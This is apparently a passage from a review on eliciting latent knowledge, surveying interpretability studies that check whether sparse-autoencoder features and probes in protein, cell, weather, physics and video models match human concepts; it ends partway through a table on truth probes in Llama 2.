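Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate by hand. The concepts include binding sites, active sites (where an enzyme carries out its reaction) and domains (sections of a protein that fold or function as a unit).

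To test whether a feature matches a concept, they choose a cutoff above which the feature counts as active, then calculate two numbers:

- Precision P: of the amino acids where the feature is active, the share that have the annotation.
- Recall R: of the annotated regions, the share in which the feature is active at least once.

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 average 0.5 but give an F1 of only 0.18. Simon and Zou count a match if F1 is above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and also on a second set of 25,000.

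A feature's F1 score can depend heavily on how recall is defined. Tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, have a domain hundreds of amino acids long, and one feature is active at just two positions in it. The feature is active nowhere else in the test proteins, so its precision is 1. If recall were the share of annotated amino acids where the feature is active, it would be 0.011, and F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead define recall as the share of domains where the feature is active at any position. It is active in all 45 of these domains in the test set, so recall and F1 are both 1.

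This is sensible for a feature that picks out one part of a domain, but it makes the test lenient. A feature that is active somewhere in every annotated domain passes with a precision just above one third, so almost two thirds of its activity can lie elsewhere. For example, three features matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which import nutrients into bacteria. One, with an F1 of 0.998, is specific to these receptors. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so a reporter that translated them as "TonB-dependent receptor" would often be wrong.

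### What the features of ESM-2 match

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept. A single layer's features covered up to 143 concepts, while a layer's neurons covered at most 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds responded to a particular kind of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what the network learned. The evidence is less clear for language models, where Heap and colleagues found that untrained networks produced features with description scores similar to those of trained networks.

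Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of its features. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. Raising three features for this pattern at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers raised them.

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same matching procedure to a much larger ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters. They found features for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, or 48.9 per cent. In the 8-million-parameter model, dictionaries of the same size had features for 15.1 or 20.0 per cent, depending on the type of autoencoder. Nearly all of the gain came from domains:

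| Kind of concept | Number | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domains | 256 | 50–72 | 193–195 |
| All others | 220 | 22–23 | 38–40 |

The larger model matched more human concepts than the smaller one, which is mild evidence against the worry that concepts become less human as models improve. Parsan and colleagues tested only two sizes, however, and don't know whether the trend continues.

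Domains are also the concepts that a sequence model's features are most likely to match, because biologists identify many domains by comparing sequences. Such a match may only mean that the network and the database group similar sequences into the same families. A match with an active site or a chemical bond is better evidence, since those concepts concern what the protein physically does. Even the larger model had features for only about 18 per cent of the concepts other than domains.

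### Two networks, four very different counts

Researchers have reported that from about a tenth to all of a protein model's features have a human label. Most of that variation comes from differences in how they count labeled features.

ESMC is a newer protein language model with 6 billion parameters. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), its developers released a dictionary of 16,384 features in January 2026, and GPT-5 wrote a description of each. The descriptions fall into 14 categories. One covers places where other molecules bind and has 2,984 features, and another covers catalysis and has 1,189.

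Full coverage is to be expected, because a language model will almost always produce a description when asked for one. Hu and colleagues do show that the features are informative. A linear classifier given only the list of a protein's 64 strongest features chose the right enzyme class out of 161 for 78.9 per cent of test proteins. The figure was 57.3 per cent for a classifier that used runs of three amino acids, and 80.5 per cent for a standard search for the most similar known protein. But the feature-based classifier doesn't use the descriptions, so its accuracy doesn't show that they are right.

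Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a much stricter rule in *RumiFold*. A feature gets a label only if it predicts a database concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. The model, RumiFold, is a version of the language model Qwen3-8B that they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. Their dictionary also has 16,384 features, and 13.7 per cent of them got a label, compared with 1.1 per cent for the untrained dictionary.

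RumiFold itself is weak evidence about concepts that arise without human descriptions, because Qwen was trained on a vast amount of human text and part of RumiFold's later training used labels for protein function. However, RumiFold receives each protein as a set of ESMC activations, and Lu and colleagues applied their rule to those too. That gives two counts for ESMC, from different layers but with dictionaries of the same size. The smallest ESM-2 model also has two counts, because Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*) labelled its features by a looser rule than Simon and Zou's.

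| Network | Study | When a feature gets a label | Features with a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2, 8 million | Simon and Zou | F1 above 0.5 for a Swiss-Prot concept | under 20% |
| ESM-2, 8 million | Setlur and colleagues | Any statistically significant association | 87–95% |
| ESMC | Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 wrote a description | 100% |
| ESMC | Lu and colleagues | Beats an untrained dictionary on new proteins | 21.3% |

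Setlur and colleagues labelled features by their significant associations with database entries, sequence patterns, position in the chain or the local shape of the protein's backbone. Shape gave the most labels, but a significant association can be very weak. On a score where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect prediction is 1, shape scored below 0.3 for 82 to 95 per cent of the features it was significantly associated with.

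Even when studies use F1, the result can depend on how they define recall. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on Boltz-2, which predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. The dictionary matched 29.1 per cent of concepts when they calculated recall over single units, such as amino acids, and 53.2 per cent when they calculated it over whole complexes. For the neurons of a mid-sized ESM-2 model, the same change raised the figure from 0.8 to 19.7 per cent.

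The share of *features* with a label also differs from the share of *concepts* with a feature. ESMC had a higher share of labelled features than RumiFold, but many of its labelled features detected protein families. ESMC had dedicated features for only 7 of 69 active-site concepts, while RumiFold had them for 19. Parsan and colleagues' 48.9 per cent is a share of concepts, so it can't be compared with RumiFold's 13.7 per cent, which is a share of features. For eliciting latent knowledge, the share of concepts indicates how many human questions a reporter could answer from single features, and the share of features indicates how much of the dictionary remains untranslated into human concepts.

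### Genes, viruses and drug resistance in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA in genomes from across the tree of life. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on one layer of its 7-billion-parameter version. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of features for protein-coding DNA, promoters (where a cell starts to copy a gene) and prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome). The Evo 2 team also reported features for the boundaries between exons and introns. When a cell makes a protein, it cuts the introns out of its copy of the gene and joins the exons together.

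Guntoro and colleagues looked for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They paired each resistance gene with another gene of similar length and composition from the same genome, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting those properties. Given a randomly chosen resistance gene and a randomly chosen comparison gene, a linear probe scored the resistance gene higher 88.8 per cent of the time, and a slightly more flexible probe did so 97.7 per cent of the time. Some dictionary features also separated the two groups, but less consistently than the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result in language models.

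### Cell models and the missing idea of control

Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million individual cells, respectively. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a dictionary for every layer of both models. This produced 82,525 live features (those active at least once in a large sample) for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

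Kendiukhov describes the Geneformer total as at least 82,525 biological concepts, but this number mostly reflects the size of the dictionaries. Each of the 18 layers had a dictionary of 4,608 features, for a total of 82,944, and all but 419 of them were active at least once. The same concept can also appear in many layers.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with known sets of genes more than chance would predict. At least one overlap was significant for 52.4 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31.0 per cent of scGPT's. One feature was most active on genes involved in cell division. But the standard is fairly loose. If a set contains 200 of 20,000 genes, 20 random genes would include 0.2 of them on average. An overlap of five would be highly significant, even though the other 15 genes might be unrelated to the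 label.

In Geneformer, a feature's label gives some indication of which predictions the feature affects. When Kendiukhov removed single features from one layer, predictions for genes that fitted the feature's label typically changed 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. The same test found no such difference in scGPT, possibly because the scGPT test used made-up activity levels.

Biologists also want to know which genes control which. A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of other genes. The activity of two genes can rise and fall together because one controls the other, or because a third controls both. Training a model only to predict gene activity does little to make it distinguish these cases.

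Kendiukhov tested this with data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in a leukaemia cell line. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the changed features corresponded to a transcription factor's known target genes for only 3 of 48 factors. A dictionary trained on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5 of 48, but those five included none of the original three, so the few successes may be mostly due to chance.

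Kendiukhov concludes that the model represents which genes belong together but very little about which genes control others. The true figure could be higher, because the database of known targets is far from complete. Still, the result suggests that Geneformer may contain no answer for a reporter to translate, even when the question is an ordinary human one such as whether one gene controls another. This problem is easy to overlook when the focus is on alien concepts. If the model contains no answer, a reporter trained to give one would have to work it out itself.

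### What the unmatched features could be

More than 80 per cent of the features in Simon and Zou's dictionaries matched no Swiss-Prot concept. This has at least four possible explanations, only one of which involves concepts that people don't have.

*Some features match known biology that is missing from the database.* One feature is active at a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix box, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has one. Catalogues of short patterns are especially incomplete. The Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 patterns as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

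The database's concepts can also be too coarse. Setlur and colleagues describe four features with the same label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", that are active on different parts of the domain. These parts differ in the local shape of the backbone, so a biologist could describe each one using existing concepts.

A feature may be an artefact of the dictionary or the data. Dictionaries trained from different seeds differ in many of their features, and Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the seed and the sample of proteins. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, point out that the databases over-represent some species and regions of the world, so a feature could reflect what people chose to sequence.

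*The feature tracks a real statistical regularity that has no biological role.* Related proteins share amino acids inherited from a common ancestor. Some of these have no particular function but still help a model predict hidden amino acids. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns of amino acids that changed together during evolution, rather than the physics of folding.

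*The feature represents something people have no concept for.* In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat useful features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

The available evidence suggests that this last explanation covers a minority of cases. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random sample of 1,200 features, then use the descriptions to predict how active the features would be in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, and it was almost unrelated to how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot annotations. Many unmatched features therefore have descriptions that predict their activity. However, Claude predicted only each feature's peak activity in a protein, and it was given database information about the protein. A description could do well on this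 test by naming the right family of proteins while missing what the feature responds to within them.

For Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that 95 to 98.5 per cent of the unlabelled features belong to groups of features that are often active together and include labelled ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 such groups, and they contained nearly every feature, so almost any unlabelled feature would be in one.

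### New biology, so far

Features have been more useful for filling gaps in databases than for teaching biologists. Hunklinger and Ferruz imagine five roles for explanations of protein models, including "Teacher", but researchers have widely adopted only "Evaluator".

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features associated with stability at high temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. These features picked out known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, as well as amino acids that nobody had characterised. Simon and Zou used a feature to suggest where certain bacterial enzymes bind sugar compounds and magnesium, but these binding sites still need to be checked in a laboratory.

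Other cases use the network but not its dictionary. RumiFold predicted that DORIP1, a protein that binds a dopamine receptor, can also cut other proteins, but nobody has tested this. When RumiFold was given the human protein TMEM68, its attention was highest on the one amino acid that laboratory experiments had shown in 2023 to be essential. Lu and colleagues say this was not a discovery, because a comparison with related enzymes would have suggested the same amino acid. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of proteins that may be unknown enzymes, but they found them by searching database entries for keywords, not by using ESMC's features.

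### An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Unlike with the SmartVault, a laboratory can measure whether a change breaks a protein even if nobody understands why. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined how mutations that change a single amino acid affect features that match known annotations. The more positions at which a mutation silenced such a feature, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. The researchers had not used these tests to find the features.

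The same approach could be extended to features that match nothing, in three steps.

1. Train several dictionaries with different seeds and different samples of proteins, and keep only the features that reappear in most of them and have no counterpart in a network with shuffled weights.

2. Make mutations that silence a feature, and compare them with control mutations that leave it active. The controls should be at positions that evolution has conserved equally well, and the model should consider them equally unlikely. Otherwise the comparison would only show that unusual mutations tend to be harmful. Then measure how well each mutant folds, binds and works.

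3. Give biologists examples of where the feature is active, along with the laboratory results, and ask them to write a rule that predicts its activity in protein families they have not seen.

The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Reappears across dictionaries | Silencing it does more harm than a control | Biologists can write a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing from the database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
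| Artefact | Usually not | No | Sometimes |
| Regularity without a role | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Concept people lack | Yes | Yes | No, at least at first |

An artefact of uneven data could remain after the first step if every sample came from the same database. At least one dictionary should therefore use proteins from a different source, such as those encoded in DNA collected directly from soil or seawater. A negative result in the second step is hard to interpret, because a protein may have a function that the laboratory didn't measure.

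The third step is the hardest to judge. Biologists might fail because the feature mixes several familiar things, because the rule is long, or because they lack the concept. Schut and colleagues' work on chess suggests also testing whether people who study enough examples start to predict the feature correctly, even if they can't say how. If they do, the concept was new to them but they could learn it. If they don't, and the feature still predicts which mutations break a protein, it would be a much stronger example of ontology mismatch than any unlabelled entry in a dictionary.

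## Weather, physics and video models

Models of weather, fluids and video are trained on measurements, simulations or pixels to predict more of the same, so they are the existing systems most similar to the SmartVault's predictor.

### Storms inside a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It was trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather. The model represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, and each of its 16 main layers computes 512 numbers at every point.

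MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth layer of the weather model GraphCast. The autoencoder had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point. Many features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over dry land in the early morning, and another tracks the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two more track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent.

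The sea-ice features are especially relevant to ELK because GraphCast may have inferred sea ice without being given data on it. But MacMillan and Ouellette claim only a correlation, and any feature that follows the seasons with the right delay would also correlate with the yearly growth and retreat of the ice. A stronger test would check whether these features change in years with unusually little ice.

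MacMillan and Ouellette also trained a dictionary on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, because the weather data has them, but most just marked particular regions of the globe. The trained model's features looked much more like weather, though the researchers made this comparison by eye. Some of the trained model's features followed the model's mesh rather than anything in the atmosphere.

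The test for tropical cyclones used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked the storms. The best single feature reached an F1 score of 0.48, while the best neuron reached 0.01. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a feature that was active everywhere would score about 0.0002. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best neuron also did fairly well, scoring 0.30.

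No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a nearly stationary pressure pattern diverts the usual weather for days. The best score was 0.1. GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart, so representing a concept that depends on how long something lasts may do little to improve its forecasts.

### One storm, many features

*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the paper's main dictionary, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for the next best. The best feature also had a correlation of 0.64 with the pressure pattern.

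To measure how many features each attribute was spread across, they divided each feature's match with the attribute by the total for all features, giving a share p, and calculated the effective number of features, 1/Σp². If two features matched equally well and the rest didn't match at all, this number would be 2. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity.

These numbers probably overstate how many features a reporter would need, because thousands of very weak matches add up. If one feature scored 0.5 and 3,588 others scored 0.001 each, the effective number would be about 66, even though nearly all the useful information would come from the first feature. The figure for intensity is especially loose, since a feature gets some credit whenever it does better than a constant zero.

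The general pattern recurred in five dictionaries trained from different seeds, but the details varied. In one, the best feature for position was not the best for pressure. From the eighth layer onward, the best feature for a storm's position matched where the storm would be in six hours more closely than where it was at that moment. A reporter that read a late layer to answer "Where is the storm now?" could therefore give the storm's future position instead.

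### Strengthening a hurricane

MacMillan and Ouellette scaled the cyclone feature up or down at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues did not alter any features. Raising the feature by 5 or 10 per cent made the storm stronger, and lowering it made the storm weaker. In both cases the storm kept roughly its usual path and died out over land. Raising the feature by 50 per cent produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

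They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure gradient roughly balances two outward effects of the wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the eye and about 29 degrees north, raising the wind from 50 to 60 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 42 per cent steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure stayed close to this balance.

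The experiment shows that the feature affects the strength of the storm. The balance could mean that the feature represents a whole hurricane, or that later layers repair whatever an intervention disturbs. MacMillan and Ouellette leave this open. Altering other features by similar amounts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Directions that carry over between fluids

Walrus is a large model that predicts how physical systems change over time. It was trained on The Well, a collection of 16 kinds of numerical simulation, including fluids, exploding stars and chemical patterns. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in Walrus's activations that correspond to physical concepts. To get a direction for vorticity, they subtracted the average activation for smooth shear flows (layers of fluid sliding past each other) from the average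 for shear flows with vortices.

Subtracting this direction removed vortices from a flow. That alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes, and suppressing all change would also keep an initially smooth flow smooth. Adding the direction is a better test, and it produced vortices in flows that would otherwise have had none. Fear and colleagues found a direction for diffusion in the same way, and one for speed by comparing identical simulations sampled at different frame rates.

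They then applied the vorticity and speed directions to other systems.

| Direction from shear flow | New system | Effect of adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vorticity | Fluid heated from below | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Vorticity | Compressible gases | More and larger rotating regions, especially at shock fronts |
| Speed | Compressible gases | Shock fronts move faster |
| Vorticity | Reacting chemicals | Moving spots turn into spirals |

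The chemical result is the most surprising, since that system has no flowing fluid. The direction may represent rotation in general, in which case "vorticity" is too narrow a name for it. But this chemical system also forms spirals naturally under other settings, so steering may only have pushed the model towards a neighbouring pattern. Steering with random directions of the same size would be a useful control.

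Fear and colleagues judged these effects mostly by eye, and the effects depended on the method. Transfer worked best when the researchers averaged the direction over all positions. When they kept the direction's spatial detail, both adding and subtracting it increased convection. Flows that were far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that their pressure and velocity became unphysical.

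### Speed and gravity in video models

Many video generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied three such models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They rendered 600 clips of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects in a physics simulator, which supplied exact values for every quantity. They added noise to the clips, ran each model on them and trained linear probes on its activations.

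A probe might succeed only because the answer is already in the video, so the same kind of probe was also run on each model's input. For gravity, probes on a single time step of the clean compressed video reached an R² of 0.07 to 0.12, while probes on the activations reached 0.41 to 0.81. Gravity shows up only in how motion changes over several frames, so the models must have combined information across frames. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about zero.

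The information was also concentrated in the part of the network's grid that covered the object. Probes that read only this region, 1 to 2 per cent of the grid, did better than probes that averaged over the whole grid. Probes that read regions of the same size elsewhere did much worse, including when the region moved like the object but on the opposite side of the picture.

The next control tested the probes on changed scenes, with a can instead of the ball, a checkerboard floor, a different camera angle or more balls. The researchers kept each probe's direction fixed and used ten clips from the new scene to adjust its scale and offset. The median R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX, but it fell from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora.

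Steering worked only for the ball's direction. In all three models, when a ball would have rolled left, pushing the activations towards "right" reversed it more often than a text prompt did. The prompt succeeded 30 per cent of the time for Wan and less than 5 per cent for the others. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer the other quantities, so they have evidence that the models represent speed and gravity but not that the models use those representations.

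These generators accept text prompts, so captions probably influenced what they learned. Kneifl and colleagues also cite Joseph and colleagues, who found that V-JEPA and VideoMAE represent speed and acceleration about a third of the way through the network. Those models learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, so they are less likely to have copied these concepts from language.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

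A network could represent objects' positions and speeds without representing the law that connects them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. To find out what it had learned, they devised the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. In the simplest version, a counter moves left or right along a row of squares.

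1. Choose the state that a model should be tracking. Here it is the counter's current square.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of move sequences with these labels.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on this dataset and record its answers for new sequences.
4. Repeat with many random labellings, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

If the counter starts on the first square, "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second, so a model that tracks position should always give the same answer for both. "Right, right" ends on the third square, so the model's answer should often differ. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same answer for equal states, and another measures how well it separates different states. Either score alone would be easy to satisfy. For example, a model that always answered 1 would treat equal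 states alike but never separate different ones.

For the planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of this state, and compared it with a model that received the true state. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

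They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. For one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

Vafa and colleagues got a similar result for Othello. A trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at separating different boards. The models seemed to group boards that allow the same next moves. Yet Nanda and colleagues could read nearly every square of the board from an Othello network with a linear probe. Both results can hold if the board is present in the activations but fine-tuning doesn't build on it. For ELK, that is a reason to freeze the predictor's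 weights when training a reporter.

### Attempts to recover Newton

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning caused the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network without fine-tuning it. The probe's readings followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90 on unfamiliar systems, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change during an orbit, such as distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits Vafa and colleagues' formulas, three of which contain a mass but no distance.

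Their tests on fluids are less convincing. In one, a probe recovered the rule that internal energy is about 1.5 times pressure, but pressure was one of the model's inputs, so the same local probe on the input should do about as well. They instead compared the probe with a regression on all the input values at once, which is a much less suitable baseline. A test on a simulated supernova was more useful. The original network predicted the supernova badly, yet fine-tuning still produced accurate energy readings, so fine-tuning can make a network appear to contain knowledge that it lacks.

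In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how the original network was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, initially random. After training, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates was too rough to calculate distances well, with an R² of only 0.86. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use.

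| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, and continue along it. With two positions, it seems to calculate a force. But the short history makes force easy to read, because for small time steps

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)².

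If a planet's coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10 to 1.16 in time steps of 0.2, its acceleration is (1.16 − 2.20 + 1.00)/0.04 = −1. A linear probe can do this calculation if the activations contain the first two positions, which are the inputs, and an accurate prediction of the third. Much of the high score for force may therefore come from the design.

The ellipse network also predicted positions more accurately, so training for prediction alone would favour it. Someone who probed it only for force might have missed that it used Kepler's concepts and concluded that its concepts were alien. The researchers had to think of the right human concept before they could probe for it, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

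Other training methods have partly recovered the direction of the force. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but expressed each planet's position relative to its star, and trained the network to predict how its own representation of the planet would change. After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the average cosine similarity between predicted and true force directions was 0.54, up from 0.34. A similarity of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, which is large for a force that always points at the star. The method that gave the best force directions did not give the best ordinary forecasts.

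Scale alone may not solve the problem. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), transformers trained to predict the next state learned every transition they had seen but almost none of the inverse transitions left out of training. Making the models up to 17 times larger did not help. The same model trained on the same paths with a compositional objective got 97 per cent of the omitted inverse transitions right. The largest model had only about 10 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

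### Models of matter

If predictive training leads to shared concepts, separately built scientific models should become more alike as they improve. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some took molecules as input in the form of character strings, and others took the positions of atoms in space. Similarity between these two kinds was lower than within each kind, but higher than the best scores for image and language models. Among models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors were more similar to the best-performing model.

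Training data seems to explain much of the similarity between models' representations. For familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than models with the same architecture. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were not very similar to those of the other good models, so accuracy doesn't guarantee a shared representation.

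The materials models made larger errors on big, complex molecules that were unfamiliar to them, and nearly all the models captured similar, incomplete information about these molecules. Compared with familiar materials, the models' representations matched less well in their local neighbourhoods but better in their overall arrangement. Two SmartVault predictors might similarly agree about a new kind of theft because neither represents what makes it different.

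### From text to raw observations

People shape physical data, even though, as Fear and colleagues point out, it lacks the explicit structure that human concepts give text. GraphCast learned from ERA5, which combines observations with a physics-based weather model, so it learned partly from equations that people wrote. It also receives quantities that people chose, such as temperature, wind and pressure, on a fixed grid. Similarly, chemists chose to describe matter as atoms, and whoever records a video decides where to point the camera.

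Researchers also look first for phenomena that have names. MacMillan and Ouellette describe about a dozen of their 4,096 features in detail and note that scientists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow. Some define it by which material travels together, and others by how well it compresses or predicts the motion. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they began with human attributes and suggest starting from the model's own features instead. No one has yet done this systematically, so the share of GraphCast's activity that matches meteorology is unknown.

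The video generators provide the best evidence in this section for the everyday concept "object". They store physical information at an object's location, and some probes trained on a ball also work on a can. However, the researchers took each object's position from the simulator, so they did not show that a model marks out objects in a way a reporter could find by itself.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained probes on VideoMAE to separate physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes behind a screen and reappears elsewhere. The best probe was right 70.1 per cent of the time, hardly better than the first-layer probe at 69.8 per cent.

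Alam reports that steering changed VideoMAE's judgement, but measured that judgement by the score of the same probe that supplied the steering direction. If the probe has weights w, adding α times its normalised direction to an activation h always raises w · h by α‖w‖. The change in score follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that VideoMAE uses the direction. Alam also found that the directions for permanence, continuity and solidity were 76 to 86 degrees apart, but random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

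There is even less evidence for the concept "person". These physics experiments used simple moving objects, and GraphCast's data contains no people. The closest evidence comes from vision models such as DINOv2, which was trained without captions and grouped photographs somewhat as people do.

A language model already has concepts such as "person" and "theft", so a map from its activations to a predictor's might supply the missing labels. Weak evidence for this comes from chemistry. Edamadaka and colleagues gave general language models molecules written in SMILES, a text notation for atoms and bonds. The representations of these models and of models specialised for such strings were about equally similar to those of models that use atomic positions. But SMILES already encodes most of the relevant structure of these small molecules, and similar representations don't show that the word for a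 chemical property would map to the right direction in the other model.

Researchers could test this on GraphCast by fitting a linear map from a language model's activations for named weather patterns to GraphCast's activations when those patterns occur. They could then use a written description of a pattern left out of the fitting, such as a weather front, to predict its direction in GraphCast. They could check that direction against labelled weather maps, and alter it during a forecast to test whether GraphCast uses it. But a linear map into 512 dimensions needs many examples, and a handful of named patterns would leave it almost undetermined. A method like vec2vec doesn't need paired examples, but so far it has worked only between models that both read text.

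## Whether a model's answers state what it knows or what people would say

A language model needs to represent people's opinions because people wrote its training text. For example, representing what a Victorian doctor would say about miasma helps a model continue the doctor's letter, even if the model has also learned that germs cause disease. A human concept inside a language model may therefore hold the model's own information about the world or only what some writer thinks, and a successful probe doesn't show which. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, since these help to predict text on the internet.

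This makes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) harder. In the earlier example, the human simulator took 1,120 units to write down, nearly all of them for a model of how people reason. If the predictor already contains that model, the reporter only has to point to the model's output. If that takes 50 units, a complexity penalty will select the simulator for any single concept that takes more than 50 units to define, rather than more than 1,120. The penalty on computation time that Christiano and colleagues preferred also gets weaker, because the predictor may already have done the reasoning that made the simulator slow.

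If a model already represents human concepts, the direct translator also incurs smaller penalties, perhaps as small as those for reading a single direction. But if another direction represents what people would say, both reporters incur the same penalties, so the penalties can't separate them. A predictor trained only on camera footage would benefit less from modeling the people who watch the footage, so it might represent fewer familiar concepts but also be less useful to a simulator.

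### True statements and likely ones

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models. They used simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also made versions of the city and translation statements with "not" added.

A probe for truth might really detect probable text, so they measured how closely the two go together in the 70-billion-parameter model.

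| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
| --- | --- |
| City is in country | 0.85 |
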